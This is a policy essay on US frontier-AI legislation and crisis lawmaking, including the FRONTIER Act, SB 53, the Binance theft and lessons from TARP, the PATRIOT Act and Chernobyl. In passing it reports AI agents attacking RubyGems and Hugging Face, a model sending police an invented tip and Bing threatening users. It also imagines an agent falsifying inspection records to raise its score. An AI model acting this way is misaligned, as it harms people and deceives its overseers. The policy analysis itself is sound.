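Safety advocates mostly disliked Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would have to decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research.

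Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The government had forced the company to withdraw two models that summer, which may explain the other choices. Requiring officials to persuade a judge protects a company from arbitrary decisions, but it also delays justified ones.

Some supporters of AI regulation also criticize FRONTIER. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. When the June draft appeared, the group's president, Brad Carson, said it would turn the floor for state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling" (ArcaMax). The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the computing and spending thresholds for coverage but not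 lower them, so it would miss equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power. Newsom made much the same complaint about SB 1047.

Advocates of light regulation worry more about passing a bad law than about passing one late. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns against heavy-handed rules that would sacrifice innovation. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who cosponsored a bill to require an off switch for AI systems, has called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". The 2008 lead limits, which Congress soon had to fix, are a good argument for this view. But they are a weaker argument against FRONTIER's reporting duties, which cost little, than against its licensed evaluators.

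Some critics on the left don't want a new statute either. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that officials could use existing laws, and that AI companies may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money. Existing laws cover hacking and fraud, but they do much less to make a company disclose, before anyone is hurt, that it has lost control of a model.

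### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone this decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10 percent.

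These warnings don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well, because they were insiders' opinions and nothing had just gone wrong. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, still called for urgent action within days, though their proposals differed widely. Ted Lieu of California promoted the off-switch bill he had written with Moran. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session.

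The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of a broader AI bill. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Many others talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority.

By 16 September, reporters were describing the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, write that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. The bill would require a kill switch controlled by companies rather than the government. Kennedy thought passing any other AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the short session after them.

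Congress already had a draft in FRONTIER, which had been before it for seven weeks, and state laws offered tested wording. But it had too little time, no party leaders who wanted a vote, and no agreement on which proposal was the remedy. In the terms Signé reviews, the agenda window opened but the decision window did not.

The November elections may have reopened it, since Democrats won both houses. A similar change helped the named product safety laws after 2006. But the president is a Republican and, as Londono notes, his administration prefers light regulation, so a strong bill would have to survive a veto.

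### What the government did without Congress

The executive branch had already restricted frontier models in June, using powers that predated FRONTIER. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these restrictions and calls the result a licensing system in practice. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

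The FAA also used existing powers when it grounded Boeing planes after a door plug blew out in 2024, but it works under published safety standards, and investigators explained publicly what had failed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Politico reported that officials decided on the June action in "a whirlwind series of phone calls" with Anthropic's executives. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the testing framework.

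An official can therefore stop a model within days, without a disaster or a new law. A statute would add a stated standard, a time limit and a hearing. Each federal draft is also meant to make its own procedure the only one. According to FRONTIER's summary, that exclusivity covers only restrictions on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration might still use export controls and give a different reason.

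### Testing the definitions on the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company's preliminary account, summarised in Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026), an engineer downloaded a malicious coding test during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved across developers' computers until they reached a service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. On the way they tampered with a developer tool and took over one of Binance's internal AI tools (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). The account does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

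If Binance's account is right, the theft passes some parts of FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk easily:

- **Size.** The loss was more than six times the $1 billion threshold. Even without the $2.85 billion that Binance says had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, about $3.5 billion remains.
- **Property.** The bill counts intangible property, which should include cryptocurrency.
- **A single incident.** The attackers prepared for months, but it was one theft.

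It is doubtful that the theft meets the remaining conditions. The AI tool would have to run on a frontier model, and Binance's published account, as reported, does not make clear which model the tool used. The model must also have "materially contributed" to the loss, which it would not have done if the thieves could have reached the wallet service without it.

The AI would also have to have done one of the things on the bill's list. FRONTIER extends California's first category to cyber weapons, but help in finding a way through one company's network is not obviously a weapon. The second category requires conduct without meaningful human oversight, and people seem to have directed this attack. But it is unclear whether a thief who types one instruction and lets the tool carry out twenty steps is overseeing it. The third is a model evading its user's control. Binance lost control of its tool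 because someone took it over, not because the model escaped.

The results under SB 53 are much the same, except that its weapons category does not include cyber weapons. Anthropic's draft lists cyberattacks among its causes, and on a loose reading the theft would count. SB 1047 had a lower threshold, but an exchange may not be critical infrastructure, so the bill was most likely to cover the theft under its final clause, on comparable harms.

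No version would have prevented the theft. All of them impose duties on companies that develop frontier models, and Binance is not one. If the theft counted as a catastrophe, FRONTIER would have required the model's developer to report it within 72 hours of learning about it, but the money would already have been gone. Blocking the model beforehand would have required evidence of an imminent danger, and nobody had noticed one.

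Ordinary security rules might have helped. They could require an exchange to separate engineers' computers from any system that moves money, limit what an internal AI tool can access, and get separate approval for large transfers. After the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Frontier-model bills were not written to stop this kind of theft, so it would be unfair to fault them for not preventing it. But headlines linked "AI" to "$6.3 billion", and a sponsor could easily present such a bill as the remedy, as Kefauver's allies did with thalidomide.

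### How the guesses compare with incidents so far

The drafters guessed that the harm would be sudden and very large, and that a powerful model would either act on its own or give someone dangerous expertise. They also assumed that the company that built the model would be best able to prevent the harm.

The attacks by OpenAI's agents support the guess about models acting alone. The agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, before they attacked Hugging Face, though the public learned of the RubyGems attack only in September. But according to Politico, none of the incidents that AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. They are reportable under FRONTIER only because its list of incidents includes any "loss of control", even if no one is injured. The bill does not define that phrase, and its meaning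 would probably be disputed from the first report.

Another gap in the 72-hour deadline is that it starts when the company learns of an incident, so it does not shorten the time the company takes to notice one. In October Anthropic disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained that the company took two months to detect and report it.

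*AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, puts the year's cryptocurrency thefts at more than $600 million by April. North Korean groups used AI in these thefts to make deepfakes, deceive people and find vulnerable software. The losses came from several thefts rather than one, and people directed the attacks. The deaths that led to the chatbot laws happened one at a time, so they could not count as 50 deaths in a single incident.

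The drafters may still be right about the worst case, because a catastrophe may look nothing like the smaller incidents before it. There is also at least some evidence of attempts to develop biological weapons. Wimbish and Dayen cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had halted several efforts by scientists whose research could have produced such weapons.

The threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is reasonable for deciding when the government can take a product off the market, but it is far too high for incident reports, because regulators need to hear about the failures that come before a catastrophe. FRONTIER partly separates the two uses, while SB 53, the law already in force, leaves out cases where a model escapes control but hurts nobody.

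## Preparing legislation before an incident

Many people who want stronger AI laws doubt that Congress will pass them in quiet times, so they propose writing the laws now and waiting for a crisis. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay for AI safety advocates, bases this strategy on the economist Milton Friedman's view that governments in a crisis use "the ideas that are lying around". In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm goes further and argues that existing proposals and relationships determine almost everything in a crisis law. The blogger's examples are the American bank rescue of 2008, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. The nuclear treaties that followed the Chernobyl accident are also often cited. In all four cases, records from the time or from people involved show what was ready beforehand.

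### Four crises and what was ready

After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, two Treasury officials wrote a memo, later known as the "break the glass" plan, on what to do if a worse failure followed. Swagel (2009), who co-wrote it, lists its four options: buying the banks' bad mortgage assets, insuring those assets, buying stakes in the banks, and refinancing risky home loans with a government guarantee. The memo assumed a fund of $500 billion. The Treasury did not ask Congress for the money, because officials thought it would never agree while the economy was still growing. Three other officials recall in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018) a fear that a refusal could set off the collapse they wanted to prevent.

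Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. In Swagel's account only the memo of options existed in the spring, although gabsherm dates the three pages to months before the crisis. The request left much of the final law undecided. It would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions, but Congress added a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, share prices fell almost 9 percent that day, and an amended version became law on 3 October.

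The Treasury then dropped the plan it had used to win the votes. Buying assets meant pricing more than 20,000 mortgage securities, and advisers expected even test auctions to take until December. Ten days after the Act passed, officials offered to put up to $250 billion directly into banks in return for shares. They could do this because the Act also let the Treasury buy "any other financial instrument" if the Secretary judged it necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted this broad wording because they doubted the asset plan. Swagel insists that the Secretary, Henry Paulson, had sincerely meant to buy assets, but adds that no House Republican would have voted for a bill to buy shares in banks. Because of the memo, officials had already thought through both plans.

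The PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, contains more text written before its crisis. Senator Patrick Leahy, who negotiated it as chairman of the Judiciary Committee, described many of its origins in the Congressional Record's *The Uniting and Strengthening America Act of 2001* (2001). A 1995 amendment to allow emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases, which the Senate set aside, defined domestic terrorism much as the new bill did. John Ashcroft, who demanded wider powers as Attorney General in 2001, had voted against that amendment as a senator. The new bill's section on biological weapons borrowed from an earlier bill by Joe Biden. Its "roving" wiretap, which follows a suspect from phone to phone, extended a power that criminal investigators had held since 1986.

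Even so, the starting text was new. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act* traces the Act to a draft that the Justice Department circulated, and says that Congress changed it substantially. Leahy added one of the clauses that best fitted the attacks, which was meant to speed up the hiring of translators. The FBI had just advertised on television for Arabic speakers, and recordings are useless if nobody can understand them in time. Leahy also said it was a "false promise" to suggest that the law could guarantee safety from another attack.

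Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks. Two members of Congress led it, and in July 2020 its staff published 54 legislative proposals. That December the public learned that hackers had entered federal agencies through software updates from SolarWinds. In March 2022 Congress required companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, to report serious cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government. Inside Cybersecurity calls the reporting requirement a key recommendation of the commission.

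But the commission's largest success came before the crisis. In *2022 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma and Montgomery (2022) count 25 of the commission's recommendations in the defence act that Congress passed on 11 December 2020, two days before the SolarWinds hack became public. Congress passes such an act every year, so the staff could attach proposals to it without waiting for an attack. Ma and Montgomery also report that Congress revised every template it passed, almost always for the better.

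gabsherm says that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the commission's recommendations. The 80 percent in Ma and Montgomery (2024), in *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*, includes those merely "nearing implementation", and their 2022 report counted a recommendation as implemented once the executive branch had begun work on it. The reporting law itself left the details to a federal agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. P'ng (2025), in *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace*, argues that the government needs a more comprehensive duty to report.

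The fourth case is international. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) describes how government experts drafted two treaties under a decision the agency's board took on 21 May. The board sent the drafts to a special conference in September, which adopted both within days. One treaty requires countries to warn others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges emergency help.

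The agency had already issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects, and an IAEA volume prints them with the working drafts of the treaties. The experts therefore had to turn existing advice into binding duties, which is much easier than starting from nothing. The treaties addressed the Soviet silence about the accident but would have done nothing to make the reactor safer. A binding treaty on reactor safety did not follow until 1994.

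In all four cases, officials saved time by starting from a list of options, sections of old bills, a commission's templates or voluntary guidelines. None of them adopted a law that was already finished, so the strong claim fails. Advocates also choose these examples because something was ready and a law or treaty followed.

### COVID-19 and the conditions for success

Governments had prepared for a pandemic too. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, they strengthened the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks, and the World Health Organization existed to coordinate their responses. When COVID-19 spread, governments still mostly acted alone. Rich countries secured far more than their share of the vaccines, and a dispute over the origin of the virus made cooperation harder.

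In March 2026, the London think tank Chatham House published a study of past crises as a guide to AI. The study treats the Covid-19 pandemic as a failure that left few or no lasting international arrangements despite more than 7 million recorded deaths. The Option Space, an AI policy newsletter, gives a slightly more favorable assessment because it counts the 2025 WHO Pandemic Agreement, the first binding treaty on pandemic preparedness. But the treaty took more than three years to negotiate, has no means of enforcement, and does not include the United States.

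Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if four conditions hold:

- the problem is clear and undeniable;
- the harm falls on all major powers alike;
- people already trust the technical experts in that field;
- institutions for coordination already exist.

The 2008 financial crisis met all of these conditions. The May 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, met only some. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks. Little changed internationally because no international body was responsible for such attacks.

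The Option Space examines the narrower question of when a warning shot leads to a treaty. Its five conditions are a capable institution, clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political incentives and an available solution. The accident at Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty, though American operators set up an inspection body that became the model for a worldwide one after Chernobyl. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit them until 1987. By then other scientists had found the ozone hole, and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes.

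Both lists come from a few famous cases whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and the conditions are loosely defined. The WHO existed in 2020, for example, but Chatham House treats it as too weak to meet the condition on institutions. The Fukushima accident of 2011 is a better test because it had the same severity rating as Chernobyl and fell under the same agency. It led only to a non-binding action plan, so a capable institution and a severe accident are not enough to produce binding rules.

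An AI incident would probably do badly on both lists. No international AI agency has the IAEA's standing, the United States and China are competing, and The Option Space predicts that the cause of an AI accident will be far harder to establish than the source of radioactive fallout. These obstacles apply much more to treaties than to national laws. Congress regulated cribs without needing any foreign government's consent, so an AI incident could lead to a statute even if it leads to no treaty.

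### Would people recognise a warning shot?

Some AI safety advocates openly want a warning shot. They reason that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction to most legislators, and that a smaller disaster would make it believable. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, saying "I hope this year we get a warning shot". Other advocates find this hope callous, and many also think it mistaken.

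Their first doubt is about near misses. When an event causes little harm, people can conclude either that disaster came close or that the safeguards worked. Those who would have to act, or would lose money by acting, have good reasons to prefer the second conclusion. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened several users. Microsoft shortened the chatbot's conversations, and many people now remember the episode as a joke.

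The cause of an incident may also be hard to establish while the public is still paying attention. Suppose an AI agent schedules maintenance for a dozen electricity companies and learns that it scores better if it marks inspections as done when they haven't been. In a heatwave, three states lose power and 200 people die. The first reports blame the weather, one company blames a contractor, and the developer says that the companies chose the wrong settings. Investigators find the false inspection records eight months later, when attention has moved elsewhere and half the public has settled on another explanation. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute expects a similar difficulty with harm to children, because causes are hard to prove when the evidence is in private conversations.

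Another objection is that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers real failures to study, as air crashes do, and not because they create political will. On this view, regulators should fix problems as they appear. That works if the early failures are small and resemble the later ones, but people who fear a sudden loss of control over AI doubt that either condition will hold.

The events of 2026 suggest that recognising a warning is only part of the problem. Within days of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, some House members treated it as a warning and wrote a bill, yet Congress had passed nothing by early December. Thalidomide did lead Congress to act, but only after Senate staff gave a reporter the story. Whether an event counts as a warning depends partly on who is ready to explain it, so preparation helps, though opponents can also prepare a rival explanation.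 Advocates and sceptics could reduce the room for argument by writing down now which events would change their minds.

### Ready for the wrong crisis

Legislation prepared before an incident is a solution that somebody already wanted. One commenter on *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* warns policymakers to expect many prepared proposals, from groups that differ widely in foresight and honesty. The PATRIOT Act included parts of a crime victims bill that Senator Leahy was promoting the day before the September 11 attacks, among them a section lifting a cap on spending for victims. In a much more serious case, American officials who had wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein since the 1990s used the fear that followed the attacks to win support for invading Iraq, which had no part in them.

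Even sincere preparation can be for the wrong kind of failure. The Treasury spent months on the financial crisis and still asked for money to carry out a plan that it dropped within days. The pending frontier-model bills would also be a poor fit for another theft like the one at Binance. Industry has its own prepared proposals, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists.

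Drafts are still worth preparing, since the alternative is a text written in a panic. The Friedman essay advises advocates to tell legislators after a crisis that their policy would have prevented it, and adds that "it helps if it's true". Each draft could state which failure modes it addresses and which it does not, so that anyone could check that claim when a sponsor reintroduces the bill.

### Drafts and standing powers

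The history of the bank rescue suggests that an AI bill drafted in advance should be a set of separate parts. One might cover a model that escapes its developer's control, another the theft of a model, and a third the access that companies give to AI tools. After an incident, legislators could introduce only the part that fits. Each part would need a sponsor and someone to update it every year, because definitions based on computing power go out of date quickly.

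Drafters would also have to choose between precision and breadth. The clause that let the Treasury rescue banks also let it rescue car makers later that year, which few legislators had expected. gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, but Swagel calls the sparseness of the Treasury's three-page proposal a "communications mistake".

Enacting a power before it is needed saves more time than only drafting it. In July 2008 Paulson asked Congress for authority to support the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and for stronger powers for their regulator to take control of them. He hoped that having the money available would calm investors, so that he would never have to spend it. Congress agreed within weeks, and the regulator took over both companies on 7 September. Swagel writes that nobody had expected to use the power so soon.

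A standing power is safer if the law defines the condition that activates it. Since 2008, regulators have scored the largest banks on their importance to the financial system, and a bank that passes a set score automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Without a defined condition, the official who holds the power decides when it applies. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare an emergency but does not define the term. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

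For AI, the trigger might be a model running on computers outside its developer's control for more than 24 hours. Choosing what the trigger sets off is harder. Suppose companies report 300 incidents a year, of which three are truly dangerous, and the trigger catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. Officials would face about 15 false alarms and fewer than three real ones a year, and it would be hard to justify taking a widely used product off the market each time. A sensible first step would be easy to reverse and put little burden on the company, such as an immediate inspection and an order to preserve records. Suspension would follow only after inspectors confirmed the danger.

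### Investigators and commissions

An independent investigator for AI would do what the NTSB does for aviation. It would first need evidence, and because companies replace models every few months, the law would have to make them keep the exact version involved in an incident, along with its instructions and logs. Investigators could then run the same model in the same situation a thousand times and count how often it fails, which would give them an advantage over air crash investigators. They would also need access to private conversations, and many qualified investigators would be former employees of the companies under investigation.

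The Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order to investigate cyberattacks. The board was modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board but could not compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI investigator would need its own statute, which should be passed before an incident because a government embarrassed by an accident has little reason to create an investigator afterwards.

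A commission suits questions that nobody has worked out yet. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes one that would report within six months on the government's role, companies' duties, information sharing, and agreements with other countries, including China. Its precedent is a task force on intelligence sharing set up in 2002 by the Markle Foundation, then led by Baird. The task force produced a plan in six months, and Baird writes that the official commission on the 11 September attacks later incorporated its findings and Congress turned them into law.

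Another, less encouraging example of hers is a congressional commission that urged the intelligence agencies after the Cold War to turn toward threats such as terrorism. Congress did not make its major reorganisation of the agencies until 2004, after the September 11 attacks. The Solarium commission did better because its members included legislators and its staff wrote bills. A new AI commission could also give party leaders a reason to delay existing bills, though Baird wants Congress to require independent reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission.

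### Should crisis laws expire?

Even with good preparation, a law written in haste may be wrong. One safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends all or part of a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has made the best-known case for using such clauses in crisis laws, notably in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argues that legislators act on financial crises before anyone understands the causes, so they adopt remedies that reformers were already promoting. Her main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. She argues that existing research gave little reason to expect several of its rules on company boards and auditors to work. Such mistakes last because the American system makes laws hard to repeal. She would therefore make Congress reconsider each crisis law after a few years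 in light of the evidence, and let regulators grant exemptions in the meantime.

John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that a crash is the one time when ordinary investors are attentive enough to defeat a well-organised industry. As attention fades, enforcement weakens and lobbyists win concessions. A sunset clause would make this worse, because the industry could end the law by blocking its renewal, without needing a majority to repeal it. The industry would also know the renewal date years in advance, and few others would be following the issue by then.

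The later history of banking law partly supports both Coffee and Romano. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter rules from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $200 billion, failed five years later, though experts dispute whether the old rules would have saved it. Coffee was right that industry wins concessions once a crisis has passed. But Congress didn't need a sunset clause to loosen the banking rules, or to correct the lead limits in 2011, so crisis laws are easier to change than Romano suggests.

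The PATRIOT Act shows how expiry dates work in practice. Sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005, which Congress extended to March 2006 while it debated them (Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset*). The Senate held two hearings on the original bill (Wong, 2005, *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I*), whereas a single House committee held eleven in 2005 and heard 35 witnesses. The ACLU, which opposed much of the Act, credited the expiry date with prompting this review. Congress then made 14 of the 16 sections permanent, extended the other two to the end of 2009, and added safeguards, such as requiring senior approval before the FBI could seek library or medical records (Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*).

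Scheduled reviews did not guarantee real oversight. The government used one of the two temporary sections to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and Brookings (2016) finds that Congress "virtually absented itself" from decisions on surveillance after 2001. But after the programme became public in 2013, the next expiry date gave its critics leverage, because Congress had to pass a law in 2015 or lose the section. The law it passed ended the bulk collection.

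The effect of an expiry date depends on whether the strongest party wants the law to continue. Intelligence agencies wanted their powers renewed, so they had to justify them to Congress, whereas banks would like many of their duties to lapse and could simply wait for the expiry date. An AI law could therefore make a government power to suspend models expire every few years unless Congress renewed it, while AI companies' duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers continued unless Congress voted to change them.

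Those duties would still need a scheduled review, because the first version will contain mistakes. Under California's SB 53, for example, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and companies' duties stay in force whether or not legislators act on the advice.
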